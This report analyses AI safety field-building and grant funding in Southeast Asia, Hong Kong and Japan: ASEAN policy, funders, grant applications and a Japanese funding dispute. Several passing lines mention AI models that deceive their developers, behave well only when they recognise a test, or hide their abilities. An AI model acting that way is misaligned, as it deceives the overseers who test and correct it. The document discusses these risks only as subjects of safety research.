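The AISA and Brookings report came out in August 2025, two months before the Kuala Lumpur declaration. It covers all 11 countries of Southeast Asia and draws on six AISA roundtables. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own roundtable, and the other eight countries shared three. The panellists included current officials, former ministers, academics and company employees. Chua and colleagues added their own research and let the panellists check the profiles of the countries they had discussed.

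This method is good for learning what well-placed people think, but it probably misses much of what volunteers do. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that officials' presence may have steered the discussions towards government policy. AISA also had a stake in some of the conclusions, since the report recommends more training for civil servants and names AISA's policy database as a starting point for making national rules compatible.

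Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had national AI strategies and had adopted, or nearly adopted, general guidelines. The other five countries had done less. Brunei's working group adapted ASEAN's guide on AI ethics in about three months, which shows that a small government can catch up quickly.

Low pay is a large part of the skills problem. An AI safety worker told the Philippine roundtable that an intern at an American or British charity might earn $26 an hour, while a job at a big consulting firm in Manila paid $650 a month, or about $4 an hour. This is only one comparison, but it suggests why a course alone will not keep trained people in the country. A foreign charity could pay someone in Manila several times the local salary and still spend less than it would on a hire at home.

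The report mainly criticises institutions for overlapping responsibilities and unfinished plans. Several ministries share AI policy in Indonesia and Thailand, and the Philippine bills of the previous Congress would have created several new bodies alongside departments that already work on AI. Indonesia's project to standardise government data lost momentum. The Philippine trade department opened a centre for AI research in 2024 and expected it to pay for itself within three years. That would be difficult for a centre that specialised in safety, since few customers pay for tests of whether a model might deceive its developers.

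Chua and colleagues make ten recommendations, four for ASEAN and six for national governments. They want ASEAN to make its members' rules compatible rather than identical, and to set up formal cooperation on research, training, data and computing. They also want it to build ties with the international network of institutes and with the Indian and Chinese bodies, which have little contact with one another, and to agree on a common position on catastrophic risk.

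They argue that national governments should begin with cheap measures, such as adapting existing guides, and teach officials about the most advanced AI. Each country should specialise, and it should carry out its existing policies before announcing more. They also recommend clearer rules for consulting outsiders and a larger presence at international meetings. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines would lead research, and the other countries would use their results. This is realistic for Singapore, but the Philippines would first have to pay its researchers enough to stay.

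### Fraud first or catastrophe first?

AISA asked its roundtable participants how governments should divide resources between existential risks and more ordinary harms, which it calls societal risks. Close to 70% favoured societal risks. The participants had chosen to attend a discussion of AI safety, so support for work on existential risks may be even lower in the region's ministries.

People who would start with local problems can point to the region's scam centres, and can also argue that basic institutions have to come first. Myanmar and Timor-Leste have no general data protection law, and in 2024 a ransomware attack hit Indonesia's national data centre. A government that cannot keep ordinary criminals out of its servers has little chance of keeping out a much more capable AI system. Local experts also have an advantage on local problems. Many researchers in California study models that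 deceive their developers, but few would notice a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice in Lao.

Strengthening institutions can also do harm. Myanmar's military government has used cameras that recognise faces and number plates, and critics say it does so to find dissidents. Giving such a government better AI could make people less safe. The case also makes the two kinds of risk harder to separate, since 80,000 Hours counts the use of AI to seize extreme power among the possible catastrophes.

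The first argument for working on catastrophic risk is that it crosses borders. A pandemic started with the help of AI would reach Jakarta however well Indonesia had dealt with fraud. The region has also neglected the subject. Chua and colleagues call it a major blind spot, and ASEAN's plan for responsible AI up to 2030 leaves it out. The first few officials to work on it could therefore achieve more than the same number added to a large fraud unit. They would also need years to learn the subject, so a ministry that waits for clear evidence of danger may have nobody ready.

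Southeast Asian officials can do little about how companies train the most advanced models, because no country in the region builds them. But Johor, in southern Malaysia, may become one of Asia's largest centres for AI computing. If governments ever agree to inspect what data centres compute, Malaysian officials will have to decide which inspectors to let in and understand their findings. Any country can also work on the kind of resilience that the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends.

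Chua and colleagues rate catastrophic risk as highly important but less urgent for the region than basic rules and skills. As a compromise, they propose that ASEAN handle it so that governments can concentrate on problems at home. A special taskforce would follow the most advanced AI, run exercises and build a pool of experts. To avoid permanent bureaucracy, it would close or merge into the existing working group after a set period unless members agreed to renew it. Chua and colleagues suggest funding it from Japanese and European development funds.

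This would save effort, but it would give the hardest subject to one of the region's weakest institutions. ASEAN normally needs every member's agreement to act. Nine months after its leaders declared a safety network, the secretary-general was still promising to establish it. If each government assumes ASEAN is handling catastrophic risk, it's quite possible that nobody will handle it. Chua and colleagues foresee part of this problem and suggest that willing members could go ahead without the others.

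Every government would also be safer with one or two officials who follow the subject, take part in the exercises and know whom to call in an emergency. This would take very little away from work on fraud. Local safety groups could brief these officials, especially in countries with no institute.

### Does multilingual work serve both sides?

Many governments in the region want AI that works in their own languages. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative* reports that several told Japan at the Hanoi meeting in January 2026 that they also wanted to rely less on foreign systems. At the same meeting, Japan agreed to help Cambodia develop a Khmer language model. Safety work in these languages seems to be a shared interest of the two sides, but how much it helps each depends on the kind of work.

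The overlap is greatest for models that companies run on their own servers, where fixing a gap in the Khmer safeguards protects Cambodians and everyone else. The benefit is smaller for downloadable models, because a determined user may be able to remove the safeguards in every language at once.

Better safeguards may prevent less fraud than they seem to, because scammers usually do not need to ask a model for anything it would refuse. A friendly message to a lonely person or an advertisement for a well-paid job in Thailand looks harmless in any language. A good Khmer filter would catch careless criminals who describe their plans to the chatbot, but stopping the others depends mostly on banks, telephone companies and the police.

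For loss of control, the overlap is weaker still. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may do this in English as easily as in Malay, so translating the test would reveal little about the problem. Building new models in local languages doesn't reduce this risk either, although Chua and colleagues count such projects as AI safety initiatives. A Khmer model could give Cambodians better access to AI and make them less dependent on foreign companies, but it would need its own safeguards.

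The safety institutes' ten-language test mostly covered everyday harms. The institutes already have translators and reviewers, so they could add questions about biological weapons fairly cheaply, though they would need to vet these people and keep the questions secret. A funder that cares only about catastrophes could pay for the extra questions, and a government could pay for the rest. The people who ran the tests would gain experience in testing for both kinds of risk.

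## 2023 to 2026: how groups seek grants

Most of Asia's AI safety groups depend on foreign donors or on their organisers' own money. A funder in San Francisco or London has to judge a course in Manila or a reading group in Hong Kong from a written application and perhaps a video call. Several groups have applied through Manifund, a website where projects publish grant applications and donors publicly decide whether to fund the projects. These applications show how much the groups asked for, whom they knew and, in most cases, how much they got.

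### Who gives money, and how to reach them

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, covers 13 main funders of AI safety. This table lists the nine that matter most to a small Asian group. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 (mostly estimates) | Can a group apply uninvited? | Time to decide |
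|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Only to its open calls | Up to three months |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | No | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes | Varies |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet running | $45 million | Yes | About two months planned |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $15 million (estimate) | $40 million | No, but Manifund suggests posting a proposal on its site | – |
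| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11 million | Yes | Five days to four weeks |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | About $10 million | Yes | First answer within 21 days |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Yes | Days, if a donor is interested |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Yes | Six to eight weeks |

Groups that rely on general applications will miss most of this money. Manifund's estimates for all 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, though that total counts some money twice, because funders also give to each other, and includes Coefficient's $1 billion for catastrophic risks in general. The six funders that take general applications account for about $142 million, or 8% of the total.

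Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. A small group's best option is the call described in *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, which covers training, events and local groups. Individuals and organisations can apply, for part-time or full-time projects. Coefficient's public lists for 2025 contain 232 grants averaging about $1.8 million, so a request for $20,000 would be tiny by its standards. Since September 2026 it has also invited founders to propose new organisations that would need at least $200,000.

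The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors. An applicant first asks for a Speculation Grant, a fast grant from one of about 40 people who each control roughly $400,000 to $500,000. SFF says it guarantees a place in the next main round only to applicants who get one. In that round, evaluators estimate how useful each additional sum would be to each applicant, since a group's first $50,000 usually does more good than its fifth. The funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software combines the estimates. The funder can then adjust the result.

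Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) don't have to convince every evaluator. In the 2025 round, one of the three evaluator panels recommended nothing for the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), but SFF still recommended a grant, mostly because of the main panel.

AISTOF is much less formal. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and it has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time employee. Its size is particularly uncertain. Manifund expects AISTOF to give $40 million in 2026 but estimates $25 million in a separate database, where it can list individual grants for only 9% of AISTOF's giving.

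On Manifund, anyone can post a proposal with a minimum and a target funding amount. Donors make offers, and the applicant gets the money if the offers reach the minimum, the applicant signs a grant agreement and Manifund approves the grant. Some donors are regrantors, who distribute money provided by others. About 167 projects received $7.05 million between January and October 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each.

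BlueDot Impact, whose courses many Asian groups use, became a large source of small grants in 2026. By November it had made 1,276, averaging about $7,200. If Dewi, the imaginary developer in Jakarta, wanted $3,000 to cover a room and food for a monthly reading group, BlueDot would probably be the best place to start. Its Rapid Grants cover events and community projects, the form takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. Someone who wanted to turn the group into an organisation could apply for a Seed Grant of $20,000 to $200,000.

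The Long-Term Future Fund used to fill much of this role. It gave individuals and new projects $5–6 million a year until 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, and in August 2026 its parent organisation closed it and started the Transformative AI Fund with one full-time employee. The new fund had not published any grants by November. The Long-Term Future Fund had provided about nine-tenths of the money that WhiteBox Research, in Manila, is known to have raised for its courses.

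Astralis is the only one of the 13 that states Asia as a focus. It pools money from more than a dozen donors to support AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, as well as work in Europe. By August 2026, it had raised or committed more than $60 million that year. It names SASH as a grantee, so Tallinn is not SASH's only known backer. The amount isn't public, but Astralis's support may help explain how SASH could hire ten people. Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, so a new group in Hanoi would need another way to reach it.

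### Four projects that applied in public

WhiteBox applied on Manifund once for each of its first two cohorts, so the four projects take up five rows.

| Project and year | Target | Minimum or lower request | Raised on Manifund | Other known money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox, first cohort, 2023 | $73,460 | $34,700 | $12,420 | About $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| WhiteBox, second cohort, 2024 | $136,240 | $86,400 | $2,005 | $93,200 from the Long-Term Future Fund |
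| AI Safety Asia's policy observatory, 2024 | $120,547 | $20,000 | Nothing | $300 from BlueDot |
| AI Safety Asia's summit session, 2026 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 offered by AISTOF | – |
| AI Safety Hong Kong, 2026 | $85,000 | $20,000 | Unclear | Organisers' own money |

WhiteBox Research's first $12,000 came from Renan Araujo, a regrantor who had run a talent programme in Brazil. Araujo had spoken to Brian Tan months earlier and spoke to the whole team on the day of the decision. WhiteBox had a co-founder of the ARENA course as an adviser, and its references included a co-founder of BlueDot and Tan's manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism. One commenter knew Tan only from an online group for organisers but expected him to carry out the plan if funded.

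WhiteBox Research's second attempt to get funding was harder, even though it now had results to show. In spring 2024, while its first cohort was still training, the team warned that its money would run out in July or August. Meta Charity Funders rejected it, and it heard of no interest from another donor network. On Manifund, 14 donations of $10 to $575 raised $2,005, about 1.5% of the preferred budget. The Long-Term Future Fund approved $93,200 in September, after the cohort had ended. According to Tan, the small donations paid part of that month's salaries, so they probably helped more than their size suggests.

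AI Safety Asia (AISA) had the clearest failure and the clearest success. Lee, a master's student building the policy observatory as a thesis project, asked for $120,547. Wages made up $100,000 of this, enough for the equivalent of two full-time staff, including a part-time translator for each of the 11 countries. The fiscal sponsor would have taken $9,117. Nobody donated or commented. The database was still running by July 2025, which suggests a simpler version was possible without the full budget.

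AI Safety Asia (AISA) asked for $60,000 to run the summit session and the follow-up calls, half of that for staff and contractors, and $40,000 for the reception. It had one offer, from Zhang at AISTOF, for the full $100,000. Applications closed on 13 February 2026, four days before the session. The offer still depended on Manifund's approval and a signed agreement, but AISA presumably got the money, since the session and the reception both took place.

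### AI Safety Hong Kong

AI Safety Hong Kong is the newest of the four applicants. Kenneth Chan, the managing director of EA Hong Kong, brought together a team that includes a technology policy adviser, a lawyer and a product manager who works on banking risk. None of them takes a salary. Their adviser, Tzu Kit Chan, has helped more than 45 university and national groups, and spent over 20 hours coaching the Hong Kong team until it could run weekly meetings reliably.

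AI Safety Hong Kong has held monthly webinars since April 2026, usually with more than 50 live viewers from around the world. Its monthly reading group gets more than 40 registrations for 25 to 30 places. AI Safety Hong Kong gives this as a reason to rent larger rooms, but only 20 to 25 people come. Accepting more registrations than there are seats might solve part of the problem at no cost. AI Safety Hong Kong is also helping students start a society at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and it has commented on the city's five-year plan.

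For $20,000, the group would continue this programme for a year, register as a legal entity and rent a small space. For $60,000, it would also apply for charitable status, translate materials into Chinese, pay for research and rent a room of its own for 12 months. The full $85,000 would add a conference for about 150 people in mid-2027 and travel for the team. These additions would cost $25,000, or at most about $170 per attendee, which is cheap for an event with several speakers from abroad.

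The group's case for Hong Kong is that Chinese AI companies increasingly register, raise money and launch products there, while the city keeps its own legal system. Some people already cross the border from Shenzhen for its events. But companies can raise money there without sending their engineers, who mostly work in Beijing, Hangzhou and other mainland cities. The bankers and lawyers who handle these deals may be easier to reach, and could ask a company how it tests its models before helping it sell shares. The group's planned research on AI in finance would suit this audience.

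AI Safety Hong Kong acknowledges that its volunteers might not have enough time after work, that people might come because they like AI but never work on safety, and that the group could remain a small English-speaking circle. Before turning to Manifund, it applied to grantmaking.ai, a new public grant round, apparently without success, since it had still raised nothing. Manifund approved the application and welcomed field-building outside the usual places, but it is unclear how much donors gave.

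Manifund also publishes experimental reviews by an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its review described the project as credible and cheap but the effect on mainland companies as speculative, and noted that some funders may avoid politically sensitive work connected with China. The comments are reasonable, though the model had little information beyond the group's own description.

### What the cases suggest

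Deadlines seem to help groups get grants. A summit has a fixed date, so a donor who hesitates loses the chance to fund it. This suited AISTOF, which exists to fill urgent gaps. The observatory would have been about as useful in March as in October, so no donor had a particular reason to act quickly. WhiteBox also had a kind of deadline, since its team might have broken up without new money, but the Long-Term Future Fund did not decide until WhiteBox's existing money was due to have run out.

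Well-known partners probably also help. A donor who had never heard of AISA would recognise Stuart Russell, and could assume he had looked at the plan before agreeing to speak. The observatory's application named a Cornell Tech professor, but she was supervising a thesis rather than vouching for AISA.

A group's track record seems to matter less than one might expect. WhiteBox got its first grants before it had taught anyone, then struggled to find donors after running a course that participants liked. But its later request, for $136,240, was nearly twice as large, and most regrantors and individual donors on Manifund cannot easily cover that much. AISA may have benefited from its record, since it had held few events in 2024 but several by 2026.

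Contact with a donor may be the most important factor. WhiteBox's breakthrough came from someone who had already spoken to Tan, whereas no regrantor appears to have known the observatory. Volunteers can arrange a short call with a regrantor months before applying, which is free and gives the regrantor time to see whether the team does what it promised.

Four projects are too few to prove any of this. The summit session had a deadline, famous partners and a willing donor, and the observatory had none of them, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference. The applications also date from different years, and AISTOF made more grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026 (28) than in all of 2025 (17). Donors may have reasons they don't mention in their comments, and groups that raise money privately leave no public application to compare. One could test these ideas properly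 by recording the same few features for several hundred Manifund proposals and comparing those that reached their minimum with those that did not.

### What WhiteBox's first cohort cost

WhiteBox raised $72,490 in late 2023 for its first cohort. This is about $5,600 for each of the 13 participants, or $7,200 for each of the ten who continued to the research phase. The separate grants Tan lists add up to $73,880, a difference too small to matter.

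The true cost was higher. Tan mentions a second grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for the same cohort but does not give its size. If it covered the $5,100 that the team wanted that spring for mentors, stipends and similar costs, the cost was about $6,000 per participant. The founders also seem to have worked without pay for the first few months, since the Manifund money covered salaries only from December 2023, and participants were mostly unpaid for their time.

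However, some of the money paid for the team to write a reusable curriculum and to learn interpretability, on which it planned to spend about a fifth of its time. A second cohort should therefore have been cheaper to teach, but WhiteBox asked for more money to run it because it wanted more staff.

The figure can't fairly be compared with the much lower one for TARA's pilot, which left out the organisers' pay. It also doesn't show what WhiteBox spent for each researcher it produced. That cost would be about $18,000 if four of the 13 entered the field because of the course, or the full $72,490 if only one did. The published results don't show which is closer.

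### Asia's share of the grants

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how much AI safety money goes to Asia. Manifund's Trace database is the largest public collection of grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion, more than 4,500 grants and over 1,800 recipients since 2003. But AI assigned most of the subject labels, and the totals for some funders are guesses, according to Manifund's *Trace*. To calculate Asia's share, someone would have to find out where each recipient works.

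SFF's 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in grants, about 1% of it for organisations that work mainly in Japan, China, South Korea, India or the ASEAN countries. SASH, with $336,000, is the only clear match among the 88 grants. Including the $719,000 recommended for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which is in Britain but studies China, raises the share to about 3%.

This covers one funder in one year and reflects one donor's priorities. The method also misses Asians who benefit from organisations elsewhere, such as a student from Manila who gets a place at MATS, and it leaves out Astralis. If half of the $100 million Astralis hopes to give in 2026 reached Asia, that alone would be nearly 3% of what the 13 funders expect to spend. Asia's share in 2026 is probably still only a few per cent.

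By comparison, China, India and Japan together account for up to 18% of the articles in ETO's broad count of AI safety research. Universities and governments pay for much of that research, so the gap does not mean that private funders are ignoring 15% of the field. China also makes it very difficult for foreign charities to spend money on the mainland. Neither reason explains why so little funding goes to India, Indonesia or the Philippines. Two likely explanations are that few groups there apply for grants and that few evaluators know the ones that do.

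### Development and corporate money

Aid agencies and companies spend far more on AI in Asia than the safety funders do, but usually for other purposes. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British aid ministry jointly support a programme called AI for Development, which pays for local research laboratories, data in neglected languages and advice on responsible use, among other things. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for this kind of work around the Bletchley summit in 2023, mainly for Africa. A Filipino team studying whether a hiring system discriminates would suit such a funder, but a team studying whether a model hides its abilities would have to explain much more about why its project fits.

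Google.org put $15 million into an AI Opportunity Fund for the Asia-Pacific region in 2024. AVPN, a Singapore-based network of social investors, runs the fund, which pays local organisations to teach workers AI skills. Google.org also supports Apolitical's courses for civil servants for a similar purpose. A worker may benefit more from this training than from any research on loss of control, but the money builds very little capacity to test or govern advanced models.

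Groups that use "safety" in the broad sense can sometimes draw on both kinds of money. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* records a commitment of $110,000 in 2025 for a 12-month project with AISA. Luminate, a foundation started by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, lists the project under "information ecosystems", its term for work on subjects such as media and disinformation. Together with AISTOF's offer, AISA found at least $210,000 from two donors with quite different concerns. But each donor wants its own results, and a small charity can end up running the projects its donors like rather than the ones it thinks most useful.

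Corporate money that is really for safety often has geographic limits. In September 2026 Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, promised $5 million for safety research, but only applicants in the United States or Britain are eligible. In October the chip company Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. The AI companies' joint safety fund, which started with more than $10 million in 2023, seems to be closing.

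The main exception is the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British safety institute, UK AISI. It is open to researchers abroad, but it isn't aid. The institute reports that the fund has reached £27 million with money from governments, companies and private donors, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution from AISTOF. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 succeeded. A laboratory in Bangalore or Seoul could compete for this money, but the fund is of little use to a volunteer group that wants to hold events.

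### Why funders hesitate, and what applicants complain about

Araujo funded WhiteBox despite several doubts. He worried that the founders were too inexperienced to run an organisation, that they would not find good mentors or students, and that some graduates would use their skills to make AI more powerful rather than safer. He also thought it might be more cost-effective to invest in people near the existing centres. He made the grant partly because so few people had tried a course in the region that funders would learn something even if this one failed.

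This last argument is strong for a first grant of $12,000 but weakens with each renewal. When a group applies for its third grant, a funder can reasonably ask what happened to the first participants, and can more easily turn the group down if it hasn't published those results.

Checking a $20,000 request from an unfamiliar city can take a funder as long as checking a $500,000 request from a well-known laboratory, because the evaluator has to find references, understand local law and perhaps arrange payment through a fiscal sponsor. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they were closing it partly because of friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. Work connected with China brings further risks. AI Safety Hong Kong, for example, stated in its application that its activities break no national security laws.

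Applicants complain most about waiting. One commenter on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* said they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without an answer. The fund apologised and promised to look into it. Slow decisions are still common. In 2026 the chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate body that helps organise SFF's rounds, admitted the year's main round had caused confusion and delays. Lightcone Commons had not published its first results by 1 November, about a week after they were due. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that expects to give up to $100 million, says it does not answer most proposals.

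Slow grant decisions hurt small groups more than large ones. An institute with reserves can wait six months for an answer, but WhiteBox had to raise money while it taught, and its staff did not know whether they would have jobs in the autumn. A quick refusal would at least let people make other plans. *Find funding fast*, a Manifund article, similarly describes how much an early yes can help.

Another complaint is that funders expect a track record from applicants who need money to build one. AI Safety Hong Kong dealt with this by working without funding for six months, which its organisers could do because they had professional jobs. A student in Vientiane probably couldn't do the same. BlueDot's small grants now considerably reduce the problem for applicants who hear about them and can write a good application in English.

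Small projects are also short of money, even though the field expects to spend nearly $2 billion in a year. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the field has too few grantmakers and moves too slowly to use its new money well, especially for small projects. The grantmaking.ai team then ran its own $1 million round, which received 581 applications and funded 33 of them at about $30,000 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round.

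The funders are cautious and the applicants complain mostly because few people with money to give know the applicants. Hiring more evaluators in California would speed up decisions but not make them much better informed. Regranting through someone who lives in the region could do both, and one proposal would try this in Japan. The fund would not need to be large, since the $400,000 to $500,000 that each of SFF's 40 Speculators controls would fund 20 to 25 groups at AI Safety Hong Kong's minimum budget.

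## 2026: Japan's dispute over money and strategy

In 2026 Koskinen, a software engineer who helps run AI Safety Tokyo as a volunteer, spent about 120 hours studying the finances and grant applications of Japan's AI safety groups. He proposed giving them another $2.1 million, which he concluded would let them employ the equivalent of 44 full-time staff in 2027 instead of 2.5. Ajay, the research engineer who teaches AI safety in Tokyo, replied in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* that money would change nothing until Japan had a field strategy, which means choosing the safety problems it will specialise in. Japan is a good place to test these views because its national institute received about $56 million in a single budget, while the groups outside government have almost nothing.

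Both writers have interests in the outcome. Koskinen's group would receive some of the money. Ajay's employer, Citadel AI, benefits from the institute's current spending because it has a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build a test environment for advanced models. But Ajay also does research with Shiba AI Lab, which would probably gain from Koskinen's plan. Ajay presents the reply as a personal opinion.

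### The groups outside government

Koskinen lists these groups and estimates their size:

| Group | People | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research, some of it presented at leading machine-learning conferences |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical research and governance |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance, conferences |
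| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks for researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Telling the public about extreme risks |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time post | The ARENA course |
| Other groups | About 25 volunteers | Almost none | Student chapters, hackathons, translations |

The rows add up to about 104 people, but some people probably appear more than once. Ajay, for example, does research with Shiba AI Lab, teaches the ARENA material and volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI. Together the groups held about 80 events in a year, a lot for people with other jobs.

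AI Safety Tokyo has published the most about itself. Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, started it in January 2023 after finding nobody else in Japan who wanted to work on AI safety. In the first year, its weekly study group met 47 times, with an average of seven people. Guest speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI. Fifty-two people came at least once that year. By the third year that total had passed 100, but average attendance was still seven.

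Most local groups attract students, but AI Safety Tokyo mostly attracts mid-career professionals. It lists members from Google, Amazon Web Services, the University of Tokyo and a law firm. They already have skills and contacts, but they have more to lose than students do, and few would leave a job at a company like Google for a six-month grant. Rogers reported that many regulars wanted to work on safety but could not find a suitable job in Japan.

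### The conference that moved to Oxford

The group's largest project was an annual conference on technical AI safety. It ran the first over two days in Tokyo in April 2024 with Noeon Research, a local AI company. Its *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) invited people to help build safety research capacity in Japan. The second conference was an afternoon of workshops with 120 seats, according to the event page *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI led one of the two workshops.

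The Technical AI Safety (TAIS) conference took place in Oxford in May 2026, with room for 300 people. Noeon Research and an Oxford University group on AI governance organised it, and MATS sponsored it. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists eight confirmed speakers, none from a Japanese institution.

Koskinen blames the move on a lack of funding. He argues that the conference was good enough for Noeon to propose it to Oxford, and that Tokyo had no funded organisations that could keep it. AI Safety Tokyo had been looking for sponsors for 2026. But Rogers had moved back to Britain in late 2024 and was at Noeon by the time of the Oxford conference, where Rogers moderated a panel. Noeon also had a British company that handled the registrations. The conference may have followed its organisers, although a paid successor in Tokyo might have kept it there.

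### Does the $2.1 million add up?

The $2.1 million is the difference between the budgets the groups expect for 2027 and the budgets Koskinen thinks would be most effective. It would pay for most of about 35 researchers and 10 other staff. He estimates that each employee costs $60,000 a year, which would put 41.5 extra positions at $2.49 million, nearly $400,000 more than the gap. He does not explain the difference in his post. The figures would agree if the average position cost about $51,000, perhaps because support staff earn less than researchers or because some people would start partway through the year. But the groups would also need computing, rooms and travel, so $2.1 million looks too low for 44 positions.

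The starting figure of 2.5 posts is also uncertain. AGI Hub's employee and TARA's half post add up to 1.5 posts, so Koskinen may expect the groups to fund another post by 2027. AGI Hub's $1,250 a month is a quarter of what he thinks a researcher costs, so its employee may not be full-time.

The speed of growth is a larger problem. The groups would have to grow to nearly 18 times their current size within a year, and most of their organisers have never managed paid staff. Hiring 35 researchers would take more than half of the roughly 60 people who now do research at Shiba AI Lab or independently. Some will be good at the job, but people who do useful work on Sundays may not want to do it full-time. Even training places don't always fill quickly. In early 2026, after the original deadline had passed, Kyriacos was still looking for nine more people for TARA's courses in Tokyo and five other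 cities.

Koskinen also gives a minimum of $426,000, which would pay for about seven people and, he thinks, remove all of the groups' operational bottlenecks. He prefers the larger sum because he expects organisations to become more effective per person as they hire their first few employees, and because the cost of distributing the money is largely fixed. He also fears that getting only the minimum would be a bad sign for funding after 2027, and says the groups would then probably choose a different plan.

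A cautious funder might prefer the smaller sum for the same reasons. Hiring seven people first could show whether the groups choose good staff before anyone pays for 44. The larger plan would also be hard to stop. Koskinen expects the organisations to grow by at least 25% a year after 2027, so they would need about 55 people in 2028, which he estimates would cost $3.3 million.

### Are researchers in Japan really half the price?

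Koskinen argues that an AI safety researcher costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much in the United States as in Japan. For Japan, he adds 50% for taxes, insurance and accounting to an average mid-career researcher's salary of 6.5 million yen, or $40,000, which comes to $60,000. For the United States, he adds 30% to entry-level salaries of $80,000 to $110,000, which comes to $104,000 to $143,000. That is 1.7 to 2.4 times the Japanese cost, so his calculation is about right.

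His choice of salaries is more questionable. Comparing mid-career staff in Japan with beginners in America may understate Japan's cost advantage. However, these groups want to hire people who can run experiments on language models and discuss them in English, rather than the average Japanese researcher. Such people could get jobs at Google in Tokyo or a well-paid startup, and would probably expect more than $40,000. Part of the advantage also comes from the weak yen. If the yen rose by a fifth against the dollar, the Japanese post would cost $72,000 and the American one only 1.4 to 2 times as much.

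The salary comparison is a decent argument for hiring in Tokyo instead of San Francisco, but a poor one for choosing Tokyo over other Asian cities, since salaries in Manila are far lower still. A funder who chose Tokyo over those cities would have to believe that Japan offers something else, such as its universities, its robotics companies or a government with money for testing.

### People who give up

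Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for around six months, found no funding and left the field. Some had already been through MATS, ARENA or another good programme. He has talked to roughly a third of the Japanese community, so he estimates that the true number is two to four times as high, or about 24 to 48 people. He does not say over what period they left, but this would be a serious loss to a community of around 100.

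Koskinen's count of a dozen people is more reliable than the estimate he bases on it. As the director of a local group, he is likely to meet newcomers who need money, so the people he has not met may have left less often. Some of those who left might have done so even with a grant, because six months is long enough to find out that they don't enjoy research. Others may have found safety jobs abroad later. Leaving Japan is also a different loss from leaving the field, and Rogers left only Japan. Koskinen could learn more by asking the dozen what they do now and whether a year's salary would have kept them.

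### Why applications fail, or never start

In 2026 people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications. They won only tiny grants for venue fees.

This record is discouraging, but it is weak evidence that funders treat Japan worse than other countries. The public grantmaking.ai round accepted only 5.7% of its applications. If each Japanese application had the same chance of success, the probability that all 20 to 25 would be rejected is between 23% and 31%. Twenty-five applications is also few for a community of this size, so many people evidently never apply.

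The most common reason Koskinen collected was time. He estimates that getting a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours in total. The second was poor odds. People expect to write ten or more applications just to find out whether anyone is interested, and they have seen friends fail. The third was not knowing the options, since many know only Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and some do not know that foreign funding exists. The fourth was vague plans, especially among volunteers who have not worked out what they would do full-time. Finally, some people cannot receive foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking rules.

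A visa obstacle kept Rogers, the founder of AI Safety Tokyo, from seeking money in the group's first year, so Rogers paid its costs personally. Once the obstacle was resolved, Rogers offered an "impact certificate" on Manifund, which lets investors buy a share in results already achieved and hope that a larger funder will later pay more for it. Commenters liked the group, and one who had met a member in Tokyo offered to buy the share. Others thought the valuation of about $60,000 was too high, or asked how much of the group's success was due to Rogers. Only 1% of the certificate was for sale, which would have raised about $600 at that valuation. Open Philanthropy mentioned the group on its website as the kind of work it wanted to fund, but had not given it a grant by 2025.

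Some of these obstacles are easy to remove. People in Japan have heard of only two funders, and one has closed, so a current list of funding sources in Japanese would help. It could include BlueDot's quick small grants, although a researcher who wants a salary would still have to complete a longer application. Most research grants have also lasted only six to twelve months, and some people have decided they prefer a secure job.

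### One application for everybody

Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders for the whole community and pass the money on. In his example, 20 people each apply to five funders, making 100 applications. With the non-profit, each person would apply once to it, and it would apply once to each funder, making 25. Each funder would read one careful application instead of 20 from people with little time to write them.

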